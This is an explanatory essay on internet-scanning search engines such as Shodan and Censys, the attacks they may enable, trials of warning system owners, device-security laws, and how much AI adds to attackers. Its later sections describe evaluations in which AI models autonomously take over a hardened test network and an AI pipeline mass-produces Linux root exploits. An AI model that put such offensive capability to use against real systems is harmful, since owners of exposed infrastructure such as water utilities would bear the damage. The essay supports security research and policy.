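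Wu and colleagues found no opt-out at Shodan, ZoomEye or FOFA, another Chinese engine. When people objected, FOFA told them to keep their devices off the public internet. This was sound advice, because an opt-out hides a device from only one engine, though Wu and colleagues thought the response aggressive. Blocking the scanners was also difficult, because FOFA switched to new addresses about every three months and ZoomEye changed its addresses too.

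Wu and colleagues also objected to how much data the engines collect. A scanner can confirm that a machine runs Redis, a type of database, by sending one word and checking the answer. Shodan also requested details, which showed that about 75% of the nearly 80,000 Redis servers it listed would give information to anyone without a password. Wu and colleagues consider this unauthorised access. They also criticised Censys for collecting more than it needed to identify some services. Durumeric and colleagues replied that a list of services alone would be of little use for getting systems fixed, because it would not reveal which ones were at risk or who owned them. The same details help attackers choose targets, which is presumably why Censys now restricts who can see the most sensitive ones.

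### Whether Chinese engines hide Chinese machines

A government worried about foreign attackers might want its country's search engines to leave out domestic machines. A comparison by Durumeric and colleagues provides some evidence on this, though they did not set out to test it. They scanned a random sample of the internet, then checked how much of it each engine had listed.

| Engine | Based in | Coverage of US sample (625 hosts) | Coverage of Chinese sample (100 hosts) |
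|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomEye | China | 56% | 70% |
| FOFA | China | 58% | 45% |
| Shodan | United States | 44% | 52% |
| Censys | United States | 86% | 93% |

Neither Chinese engine was hiding everything in China, and ZoomEye covered China better than it covered the United States. FOFA's lower figure for China could be due to some filtering or to the way FOFA scans. The test included only 100 Chinese hosts of all kinds, so it could easily have missed a rule that hid only power stations or government networks.

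### Could criminals scan for themselves?

Matherly's main defence was that criminals had other ways to find targets. He told CNN that they could do the same job with botnets, networks of hijacked computers, without anyone detecting them. This was certainly true of skilled attackers. In 2013 the Michigan researchers also released ZMap, a free program that could check one port on every internet address in 45 minutes, according to *Censys Retrospective*. The Mirai malware did its own scanning to find victims.

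But this defence doesn't apply to people who can't run a scan or make sense of the results. ICS-CERT warned in 2012 that cheap exploit tools had "dramatically lowered the skill level" novices needed, and Shodan similarly lowered the skill needed to find targets. On criminal forums, Trend Micro found tutorials for automating Shodan searches and a program with ready-made searches. Bada and Pete (2020) found enough discussion of Shodan on underground forums to base a study on it, *An exploration of the cybercrime ecosystem around Shodan*. People with good scanners of their own would have had less need for this help.

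The origins of Censys also support the critics. Durumeric recalled that ZMap scans were "painful to run" and that his team regularly had to answer questions for other people. Many cloud companies forbid scanning, and a scan produces a lot of data that someone has to interpret. If this was too much trouble for many academic researchers, it must also have stopped some criminals.

Matherly was therefore right about skilled attackers but wrong about beginners, though Shodan alone didn't help beginners much because they lacked exploits for most of the devices they could find. AI can now help them with the exploits, which makes a list of targets more dangerous. But AI can also do the scanning for them, so restricting Shodan would protect less than it would have in 2013.

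### Insecam

Regulators treated Insecam much more harshly. In November 2014 the website showed live pictures from about 73,000 cameras around the world whose owners had never changed the default password. Visitors could look into shops, car parks, living rooms and children's bedrooms. The site's stated purpose was to show people why security settings matter. Britain's information commissioner warned the public about it, and privacy regulators from Canada, Britain, Australia and elsewhere wrote to its anonymous operator and demanded its removal.

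Shodan listed cameras too, but a Shodan user usually had to take another step to see anything private. On Insecam, the harm was done as soon as a visitor opened the page. Its pictures also showed identifiable people in their homes, which gave privacy regulators a clear reason to act. The difference between the two sites narrowed in 2015, when Matherly began collecting screenshots.

The pressure on Insecam only partly worked. The site stayed online for years, but its operator said he had removed cameras that showed private places and would take down others on request. A camera removed from the site still had its default password unless the owner changed it.

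### Four controllers on Shodan

Bodenheim tested whether being listed on Shodan brings attacks. He put four real industrial controllers online for 55 days as decoys and told nobody about them. Two kept their normal banners. He changed the third controller's banner to name the make and model, and replaced the fourth's with random text.

Shodan first tried to connect to each controller within four days. A user could find the third controller through Shodan's website after seven days, the fourth after about 14, and the other two after about 19. (The engines have become faster since. In a test with 100 decoys in 2024, Censys took an average of 12 hours to make contact and Shodan took 77.)

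Bodenheim then compared traffic in the weeks before and after each listing, and found no clear rise. About 40% of his comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, but traffic to some of the controllers fell over the 55 days on some measures, so these differences don't indicate a general increase. His intrusion detection software raised more than 14,000 alerts, but none were for an attack aimed at control systems, and nobody tried the default password.

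This is only partly reassuring. One of the four controllers had a random banner and was almost impossible to find by searching. The other three spent a combined total of about 120 days on Shodan. If attacks arrive at random, seeing none in that time is still compatible with an average of one attack on each controller every 40 days. All four controllers were also the same make and on the same network.

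Trend Micro's Kyle Wilhoit had got very different results in 2013. His three decoys attracted 39 attacks in 28 days, the first within 18 hours. But Wilhoit had advertised them on Google, Shodan and Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and had used names such as "SCADA-1" that identified them as control systems. Some were also much easier to attack than Bodenheim's. An intruder could apparently change the settings of a simulated water plant by editing a web form, while Bodenheim's controllers required a password and specialised software. Wilhoit's experiment shows that people will attack a control system if it is easy to find and use, but it can't show how much Shodan contributed.

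The random banner hid a controller from searchers. Bodenheim asked another researcher to find controllers of this make on Shodan. The controller whose banner named its model came up in most of his searches, while the one with random text came up in only two, each with more than a million results. As with disguised websites, an attacker who runs his own scan can still reach the device.

### Showing servers to one engine at a time

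Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment for *Cloud Watching* (2023). They set up decoy servers on 33 addresses at Stanford University and controlled what Censys and Shodan could see by blocking their scanners' addresses.

Eight addresses that had hosted nothing for at least four years served as a comparison group, and their decoys were hidden from both engines. The researchers divided another 18 addresses with the same history into six groups of three and let one engine find one service in each group. The service was a web page, a modern remote login (SSH) or an older, less secure one (Telnet). The last seven addresses had been listed in the past, but their new decoys were hidden from both engines. The researchers excluded traffic from Censys and Shodan themselves and counted other traffic as malicious if it tried to log in, get around a login or change something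 on the server.

The table gives the malicious traffic per hour as a multiple of what the comparison group received.

| Service | Shown to Censys | Shown to Shodan | Listed only in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH login | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet login | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Malicious traffic was higher for every service in every group. Much of the extra traffic came in short bursts, probably because attackers had just found the server on a search engine. Attackers also tried about three times as many different passwords on listed SSH servers as on unlisted ones.

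The last column suggests that attackers keep using old lists, so removing a machine from a search engine may not bring its traffic back to normal. But unlike the addresses in the other groups, these seven had been used by the researchers to scan the whole internet for at least two years, which may have drawn attention to them regardless of any listing.

Each group also had only three addresses, so a single persistent attacker could change the result a lot. Elsewhere in the same paper, Izhikevich and colleagues show that identical servers on neighbouring addresses can receive very different traffic. In Singapore, about a thousand times as many addresses on one network contacted one of four such servers as contacted the others. The increase for web pages is large and appears with both engines, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the exact multiples are uncertain. The experiment also counted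 only attempts, and how many would have succeeded depends on the owner's passwords and updates.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of target. Izhikevich and colleagues used services that almost anyone can attack with a list of common passwords or a published exploit. Bodenheim used industrial controllers, which few criminals in 2014 knew how to attack or could make money from. A listing lowers f for both kinds of target, but it brings more attacks only if people also have the skill and a reason to attack. Bodenheim's result is therefore not a good guide to what happens once AI supplies the skill. Durumeric and colleagues say that there was little evidence of attackers using Censys in its first few years, but that this has changed.

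### AutoSploit

In January 2018 someone using the name Vector posted a program called AutoSploit on GitHub. Users typed in the kind of system they wanted to attack. AutoSploit then collected matching addresses from Shodan and ran exploits from Metasploit against them, so users no longer had to match targets with exploits.

Many security professionals feared mass attacks by people who didn't understand what they were doing. Richard Bejtlich, a well-known security writer, said on Twitter that the program's connection to Shodan "puts it over the edge". He saw no legitimate reason to put mass exploitation "within the reach of script kiddies", people who run attack tools they couldn't have written. Vector replied that information should be free and that responsibility lay with whoever used the program.

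Others pointed out that AutoSploit only joined two tools that were already public. The connection wasn't entirely new either, since Bodenheim had noted four years earlier that Metasploit included a module for searching Shodan. AutoSploit saved its users some work but gave them no new exploits.

No wave of break-ins is publicly known to have followed, probably in part because most of Metasploit's exploits were for old flaws, and running them against a long list of machines without checking each one rarely works. In the cost formula, AutoSploit reduced f and K but left q, the chance of success, very low. It also carried some risk for the user, who needed a Shodan account and had to launch the attacks from a machine that investigators might trace. An AI agent can raise q by checking what each machine is running and trying something else when an exploit fails.

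The lack of a known wave of attacks is weaker evidence for AutoSploit than it was for SATAN, because in SATAN's time CERT/CC at least counted incidents each year. An attack with AutoSploit looks much like any other attack with Metasploit, so attacks could have increased moderately in 2018 without anyone connecting the increase to AutoSploit.

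## 2014 to 2026: getting owners to secure exposed systems

When ICS-CERT left Shodan alone and told owners to secure their machines, it assumed that owners would act once they knew. In 2014 researchers tested that assumption on a large scale by warning some network operators right away and others later. The warnings helped, but in later trials most recipients fixed nothing.

### Looking up your own machines

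A company can search Censys or Shodan for its own internet addresses, or for its name in the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It may find a test server a former employee left running, or a camera system a contractor installed. Because staff keep connecting new machines, Censys and its competitors sell continuous monitoring, which they call *attack surface management*.

A company that finds its own machine this way usually knows who has to fix it, but it can only search for addresses and names it knows about. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) describes a July 2026 warning from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that absorbed ICS-CERT. CISA said utilities and their contractors may install cellular modems without recording them. A controller behind such a modem uses one of the phone company's addresses, so the utility won't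 find it by searching its own addresses.

Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, sends free reports to network owners who sign up and to national response teams. Its *Accessible ICS Report* lists the address, port and protocol of each industrial control device it finds, and often the manufacturer. That is usually enough for the owner to find the device and put it behind a firewall. The report contains some errors, because a device may go offline before the report arrives and attackers sometimes fake replies to the scans. The larger problem is that the network owner is often an internet provider that doesn't run the device.

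CISA also scans American organisations that ask it to. It has said participants typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year. But organisations that volunteer for scanning probably care more about security than most, and some would have improved without it.

### The Heartbleed trial

Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed on 7 April 2014, let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Although it was in the news around the world, a scan by Durumeric and other researchers on 24 April still found almost 590,000 vulnerable machines.

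The researchers left out two organisations that did not manage the machines on their networks, and devices such as home routers, which owners often had no way to patch. For the remaining machines, they looked up the "abuse" address, where people report spam and attacks. This gave them 4,648 contacts for about 213,000 machines. They e-mailed a random half on 28 April and the other half on 7 May.

Within a day, 20.6% of the operators in the half e-mailed first had fixed at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of those still waiting. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The e-mails therefore prompted roughly one in eight operators to start patching who would not otherwise have done so by then. An operator with hundreds of vulnerable machines counted as a success after fixing one.

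All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already learned about Heartbleed from the news and had taken some steps against it. They most often explained that their own scans had missed the machines that were still vulnerable, or that they did not control those machines directly. They learned from the e-mail which machines these were.

### Whom to tell, and how

Most flaws never get that much publicity. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested warnings about three less famous problems: exposed control systems, servers with apparent gaps in their firewalls, and machines that attackers were using to amplify floods of traffic. They randomly assigned contacts to get a short e-mail, a short e-mail with a link, or a long e-mail. For other contacts, they asked a national response team or US-CERT, the American team, to pass on the warning.

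Long e-mails sent directly to the network's abuse address worked best. After two weeks, the contacts who were sent them were three times as likely as the control group to have secured at least one control system. For the firewall problem they were 2.4 times as likely, but this was compared with the 25 days before the e-mails rather than with a control group, because the researchers wanted to warn everyone before publishing a related study. For the amplifiers, no kind of warning had a clear effect.

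The totals are less impressive than these ratios. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li 2019), a fuller account of the trial, reports that the best treatment got no more than 18% of contacts to fix anything. Most of the contacts who acted secured only some of their machines. The scans also couldn't distinguish a repaired machine from one that had gone offline or changed its address, so the true repair rates were probably lower. The same problem affected the control group, so the warnings still seem to have had a real effect.

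Asking an agency to pass on the warning worked less well than contacting operators directly. Two days after the control-system warnings went out, 6.8% of directly contacted operators had acted, compared with 1.7% of those the researchers tried to reach through national teams and 1.0% of those they tried to reach through US-CERT. One national team told the researchers it had received nothing from US-CERT.

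The wording made less difference. Long e-mails did better than short ones at first, but the gap was not statistically significant. German and Dutch translations seemed to do worse than English, though these groups were small. The reason may be that some recipients suspected phishing when an American university wrote to them in their own language. A second e-mail a month later had no effect on people who had ignored the first.

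Also in 2016, *Hey, You Have a Problem*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, described a similar trial with 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most had known flaws in WordPress, for which updates already existed. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws that their owners probably didn't know about. The researchers divided the sites into five equal groups and warned four of them, with reminders every two weeks.

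| Who received the warning | WordPress sites fixed after a month | Popular sites fixed after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses such as "webmaster" | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered contact for the domain | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting company | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Response teams and other coordinators | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Many WordPress owners were updating anyway, so the warnings led to fixes at only about one site in 40. Among the popular sites, they led to fixes at about one in ten. Nine of the popular sites had the same flaw in a script from an outside supplier, and all nine became safe on the same day, so one repair by a supplier can do as much as nine successful warnings to site owners.

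### Why warnings fail

Many of the warnings never reached anyone who could act on them. Stock and colleagues found that recipients opened only 2,064 of 35,832 reports. When someone opened a report, the owner fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. That rate might be lower if warnings reached every owner, because people who read such reports are probably more careful than people who don't.

The researchers often could not find a valid e-mail address. For half of the WordPress sites in the first group, messages to every standard address bounced. The researchers could find no registered e-mail address for about a fifth of the second group. Spam filters stopped some of the messages sent to valid addresses.

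People also have good reasons to distrust a stranger who writes that their server is unsafe and asks them to click a link. One hosting provider threatened to sue the researchers' university. A closed community of security professionals who already knew and trusted one another accounted for about half of the reports on popular sites that the coordinators' group opened.

Sometimes the message arrived but nobody took responsibility for it. Five hosting companies were responsible for 2,082 of the vulnerable sites, and none opened a report. Eighteen of the 20 national response teams reacted to the researchers' e-mails, but ten of those opened no reports. *Make notifications great again* adds that recipients may misunderstand the warning. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, a follow-up with more than 24,000 domains, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues also tried telephone calls and social media but found no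 clearly better way to reach people.

Even a fairly successful warning campaign may do little to discourage attackers, though it protects the owners who act on it. If warnings remove 11% of 100,000 targets, an attacker with a good index can skip those and still has 89,000 left, each as profitable as before.

Warnings work better when the sender already has a relationship with the owner. Stock and colleagues cite an earlier study of hacked websites in which messages through Google's service for site owners made cleanup 50% more likely and shortened infections by 62%. The owners had registered with Google, so Google could reach them and they had a reason to trust it. If Google was flagging their site, they also had a reason to act quickly. A search company may be better at warning owners than at stopping attackers from searching.

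An internet provider has even more influence over its customers. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a provider that put some customers with vulnerable servers in "quarantine", restricting their internet access until they fixed the problem or lifted the restriction themselves. Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who only got an e-mail. More than half of the customers who heard nothing also appeared to fix it, largely because many of the servers were online only briefly. Even so, the e-mail rate was far above the rates in the other trials.

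### Duties and advice

CISA has used both advice and orders to get exposed systems secured. Its *Stuff Off Search* guidance tells organisations to look themselves up on Shodan, Censys and similar services, decide which machines need to be online, and secure those that do. The guidance is voluntary, and there seems to be no published measure of how many organisations have followed it.

In June 2023 CISA issued a binding directive requiring federal civilian agencies to secure exposed management interfaces, the login pages and other connections that administrators use to control equipment such as routers and firewalls. Once an agency finds an exposed interface or CISA reports one to it, the agency has 14 days to take the interface off the public internet or put a separate access control in front of it. The directive doesn't cover the armed forces, state governments, utilities or private companies.

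Soon afterwards, Censys looked at more than 50 federal agencies and their branches and found hundreds of devices that the directive covered. It is hard to say how much changed without a comparable later count. But the directive deals with the usual reasons that warnings fail. CISA knows whom to contact, the agency knows the message is genuine, and someone has a deadline.

Owners may also move quickly without a legal duty if they fear an attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that owners of servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product, normally upgraded about 1.9% of them a month. Then CISA added two Cleo flaws to its list of exploited flaws, and a ransomware gang claimed responsibility for attacks. By January 2025, owners had upgraded 63% of the Cleo servers still online. Federal agencies must fix the flaws on CISA's list, but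 for everyone else it is only advice. The data can't separate the effect of the listing from that of the gang.

Governments can also put duties on device makers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took this approach with TRENDnet, which sold home security cameras. A software fault let anyone watch live video from some of the cameras without a password, even when the owner had set one. In January 2012 a hacker published the flaw, and others posted links to the live video from nearly 700 cameras, some of which showed sleeping babies.

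The FTC accused TRENDnet of misleading customers by calling the cameras secure. Under a settlement announced in 2013, TRENDnet had to set up a security programme, submit to outside audits for 20 years, tell customers about the flaw and help them fix it. The settlement included no fine and bound only TRENDnet, but other manufacturers could see from it that the FTC might act against them too.

TRENDnet had released a fix and e-mailed registered owners in early 2012, but it estimated that only about 5% of buyers had registered. The FTC could order the company to contact its customers, but the company didn't know who most of them were. There is no good public count of how many cameras were eventually fixed.

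Rules against shared default passwords avoid this problem because makers have to act before they sell a device. The Mirai malware spread by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. Since January 2020, California has required makers of connected devices sold there to include reasonable security features. For a device that people can log in to from outside the local network, a maker can satisfy the law by giving each device its own password or making the user set a new one before first use. Public prosecutors can enforce the law, but buyers can't sue under it.

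Britain's rules took effect in April 2024 and apply to makers, importers and sellers of consumer devices. Passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user, and makers can't use easily guessed sequences. They must also say how to report flaws and how long they will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and sets duties for handling flaws after a product is on sale.)

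There is no strong evidence that either law has reduced break-ins. The laws should make attacks like Mirai's harder, but they wouldn't have fixed TRENDnet's cameras, which ignored the password. They also apply to new sales, while old devices stay online. The British rules leave out most industrial equipment, although Censys' *Research Report* found about 1,700 exposed control devices in Britain, many of which probably had default passwords.

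Industrial hardware can also stay in use for 20 to 30 years, according to *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026). If owners replaced a twentieth of it each year, a rule for new devices would cover only a fifth of the equipment after four years.

### Four hundred water systems

Censys had more success with American water systems. Censys (2024) described how a Russian group had made water tanks in Texas overflow by using control screens that anyone on the internet could reach. That October, its researchers found nearly 400 similar screens at American water facilities, all running the same web-based product. Many showed tank levels or pumps to any visitor, and 40 let anyone operate the equipment without a password.

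Censys gave the list to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, and to the product's maker. Censys reported that owners had secured 24% of the systems within nine days and 58% within several weeks. By May 2025, fewer than 6% still let visitors view or control the screen without a password.

The clean-up had no control group, and some utilities would probably have secured their screens over those seven months anyway, especially after the news from Texas. The account also comes from a company that sells exposure monitoring and has an interest in showing that its data is useful. But securing a quarter of the systems in nine days is much faster than anything in Li and colleagues' trial, where even the best e-mails got fewer than a fifth of contacts to fix any machines within two weeks.

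The EPA managed this without a rule on exposed screens. In 2023 it had told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court. But the utilities still knew the EPA as a regulator. The maker could presumably contact its customers and explain which setting to change. With only a few hundred systems on the list, people could also follow up on each one.

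### A hundred and thirty-four thousand control systems

The worldwide figures are much less encouraging. In its October 2026 report, Censys counted about 134,000 exposed machines running industrial control systems, up 4% from about 129,000 in 2024, despite the alerts, reports and guidance. Pogorelec notes that exposed AI software grew by 63% in nine months, from 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026.

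Attackers were exploiting this exposure. Censys describes federal warnings from July 2026 about attacks on water systems in at least seven states. The intruders disconnected controllers and changed passwords to lock out the operators. Some towns had to tell residents to boil their water.

No single company or regulator could deal with 134,000 systems as the EPA and one manufacturer dealt with 400, because the systems come from many manufacturers and are spread around the world. About 70% are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records name the carrier instead of the operator. Verizon's cellular network alone has a tenth of them. Verizon can't reconfigure a utility's controller, but it presumably knows who pays for the modem. It could pass on a warning or restrict the connection, much as the provider in Çetin and colleagues' study did.

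People are putting new AI software online faster than anyone can warn them. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, has included a control panel since 5 January 2026. Six days after that release, Censys found two exposed panels, and by 7 April the count was 85,478. The most common product is n8n, which connects AI agents to other services, with nearly 114,000 exposed systems. Having one known maker evidently isn't enough to get these systems secured, since people can install n8n on their own servers, and its maker may not know who they are or be able to change their settings.

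These counts are a poor measure of how many systems an attacker could break into. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that about 77,000 of the n8n systems ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw, but Censys did not establish whether attackers could exploit them. Some exposed systems have strong passwords, and some are honeypots. The counts also give a hotel's heating controller the same weight as a town's water pump.

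Counts of exposed control systems vary widely by source. Kopriva (2024) reports in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet* that in April 2024 Shadowserver counted 61,700 systems, Shodan 111,100 and Censys 237,200. When he limited the Censys search to common industrial protocols, its total fell to 106,200. Umbelino, of the security company Bitsight, counted around 180,000 addresses a month in 2025, but warns that many devices change addresses often, so one device can appear more than once.

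Even the 4% rise is uncertain. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* gives an earlier Censys figure of 138,000 control systems for 2026, which would have been a 7% rise. Censys (2026) reports removing some machines in August after deciding they probably weren't control systems. Censys has a commercial reason to make exposure look alarming, but this correction made the rise smaller.

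A worldwide total can also hide progress, because newly exposed systems offset the ones that owners secure. Censys reports that Europe's share of exposed control systems fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, possibly in part because of new EU security rules, though the data can't show the cause. Securing all 400 water systems would have lowered the worldwide total by only 0.3%, about a tenth of what Censys removed in its August correction.

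## 2024 to 2026: how much AI adds to what a search engine already gives

Many exposed control systems have stayed online for years without trouble, probably in part because few people knew how to attack them. AI could change that, but only if it gives attackers something they can't already get from a search engine. Companies and researchers began trying to measure this in 2024, and their early results showed little difference between AI and search. By late 2026, models were writing new exploits and breaking into test networks by themselves, which made the comparison with search much harder to interpret.

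### The search baseline

The *search baseline* is what the same attacker could do with a search engine and public tools but no AI. Uplift can then be written as

uplift = P(success with search and AI) − P(success with search alone)

where P is the probability that the attacker succeeds. Suppose 10% of beginners can break into a test network with a search engine, and 15% can with a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift is five percentage points. If the comparison group had no internet access at all, the chatbot would get credit for everything Google could have told them.

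In its first reports on hackers who used ChatGPT, OpenAI compared what they gained from it with what public tools without AI already offered. In February 2024 it closed accounts that five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used for tasks such as translation, research and fixing code. It concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those public tools. In October it reported that CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group that attacks industrial controllers, had asked ChatGPT for default passwords, and it reached much the same conclusion.

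That seems right for a default password, which is often in the manual. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it relied on conversation records rather than an experiment. It could see what the hackers asked, but not how long they would have taken to find the answers elsewhere or whether they would have given up.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more thorough assessment in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They defined *marginal risk* as the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. Their six steps are to describe the threat, assess the risk without the model, assess the existing defences, look for evidence that the model adds risk, ask how hard the added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. For automated searches for software flaws,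 they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low at the time, partly because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too.

Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on defences. A model that doubles the number of people who can exploit a flaw adds little risk if every owner has already installed the patch, but a lot if the flaw is in controllers that nobody updates.

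California put a version of the search baseline into law in 2025. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form. This exception covers only information that a model outputs, so a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can still count as a catastrophic risk, even if the method is public.

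This kind of comparison doesn't account for attackers who could have found an answer but wouldn't have bothered. That weakness was already clear in the 1995 argument over SATAN, a program that looked only for public flaws but saved people the work of collecting them.

### Meta's 62 volunteers

Meta ran the best-known early experiment and published it in July 2024 with the release of Llama 3 405B, then its largest open-weight model. *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 Meta employees attacked practice networks. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical jobs but little hacking experience. Everyone first used the internet but no AI to attack one network, then used both the internet and Llama to attack a different network of similar difficulty.

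The novices completed about a fifth more stages of the attack with Llama, and the experts completed slightly fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Meta concluded that the model gave no significant uplift over searching the internet.

The main weakness is that everyone used the model second. They had practised by then, which would make Llama look more useful than it was. They may also have been tired, or the second network may have been a little harder, which would have the opposite effect. Meta could have separated these effects by giving half the volunteers the model first and varying the order of the networks.

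The experiment was also small. A comparison with 31 people in a group will often miss an average improvement smaller than about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results vary). The result therefore makes a very large uplift unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one, especially for the novices.

The volunteers also differed from real attackers, who may have weeks to work and a strong motive. Llama only gave advice, while the volunteers did the hacking themselves. The study is decent evidence that a 2024 chatbot did not turn technical employees into much better hackers in one sitting, but it provides almost no evidence about agents that run the tools themselves.

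### One student in a hacking contest

Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, studied an agent-based system but had only one novice, a computer science student who was also one of the paper's two authors. She had about six years' experience running and engineering computer systems but had never entered a hacking contest. After practising on challenges from another competition, she tried five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. She used CAI, a free program that connects language models to hacking tools, mostly with two older Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7.

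The researchers compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same contest.

| Challenge | Student with CAI | Average time in survey |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a feedback program | 7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Get past a website's restrictions | 1 hour | 0.8 hours |
| Decode a text message | 1 hour | 2.3 hours |
| Take apart a Windows program | 4 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Break a messenger's encryption | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.3 hours |

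She solved four of the five, which is impressive for a first attempt, but she was faster than average on only two. During the slowest challenge she solved, CAI couldn't use a debugging tool properly, so she did a calculation by hand. She also tried far more strategies than most people, 19 on that challenge compared with an average of 4.4. CAI seems to have made it easy for her to try things, without helping her much to choose what to try.

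These results don't measure uplift over search. Nobody tested the student on similar challenges without AI, so she might have been able to solve some of these without it. The survey group can't serve as the search baseline either, because only 31% of respondents had no experience with AI in their work. Some of the averages also come from very few people, and only four respondents reported whether they had solved the Windows challenge.

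Schachner and Wachter were mainly interested in learning, and their evidence on that is more useful. The student had found hacking contests intimidating because she didn't know where to begin. CAI broke each problem into steps and suggested tools, and afterwards she felt able to do beginner challenges without it. A search engine can return a tutorial for each tool, but the searcher has to know which tool to look up.

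### What a fair comparison needs

A 2025 biology experiment used the kind of design that the hacking studies lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either ordinary internet resources alone or the same resources plus leading AI models. Both groups worked on the same tasks during the same eight weeks, so practice and fatigue should have affected them about equally.

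The researchers blocked AI services for the internet group on the computers and the network, and later asked whether anyone had used them. Everyone had the same AI training before the random assignment, so a poor result for the AI group would not simply reflect a lack of training. The models' safety filters were off. The assessors didn't know which group a participant was in, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance. They also recorded intermediate steps, which matters when few people in either group finish a task.

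A hacking version of the biology trial could give beginners the same test network, public tools and several weeks, and give half of them an AI agent as well. It would be easier to run because a computer could record every step. It would need defenders who respond to alarms, since a beginner with an agent might get further into the network but also get caught sooner.

### Twelve break-ins in twelve attempts

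The largest change since 2024 is that a model can now act without a person carrying out its advice. The AI Security Institute's December 2026 test of OpenAI's models is the clearest published demonstration. The test used a simulated network, Zero Energy, which represented a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separately managed Windows networks with encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

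Each model began on a machine that could connect to the research network, but it had no password for any account there. Its goal was to take administrative control of the network's Windows machines, and the institute gave it no plan for doing so. The models studied how the network's services worked, tested their ideas and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier tests.

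GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median cost of $429, and an unrelated fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though Thesis9 notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, though that would hardly matter to an attacker who can try again.

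The models had other advantages besides the missing safeguards and defenders. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. The test was therefore closer to an attack by someone who already had a foothold than to one by an outsider.

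Other conditions made the task harder, or at least less like a real break-in. The network had no careless employees to trick and no forgotten old systems. The models also had no internet access, so the test measured how well they could use the extensive public security knowledge they had learned in training, without looking anything up.

The result doesn't give an uplift figure, because AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours for an earlier network, The Last Ones. If Zero Energy also took 20 hours, an expert charging a hypothetical $100 an hour would cost $2,000, about 12 times as much as the model's median run. The true ratio is probably higher because Zero Energy is much harder.

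Another outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests more caution. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of real software, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two tests used different targets, so "hardened" may not mean the same thing in both. GPT-6 Astra was also barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, which could easily decide the outcome of an attack on a monitored network. It succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

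### About $1,280 for each Linux exploit

A month before the institute published its test, OpenAI showed how cheaply agents could produce exploits in bulk. In mid-October 2026 it used an unreleased model to examine the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Some agents looked for possible flaws, others tried to trigger each one on a test machine, and others tried to turn the confirmed flaws into exploits. The Hacker News reported the following results in *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026).

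| Stage | Number | Total cost divided by number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Flaws reproduced on a test machine | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working exploits that give full control | 948 | $1,280 |

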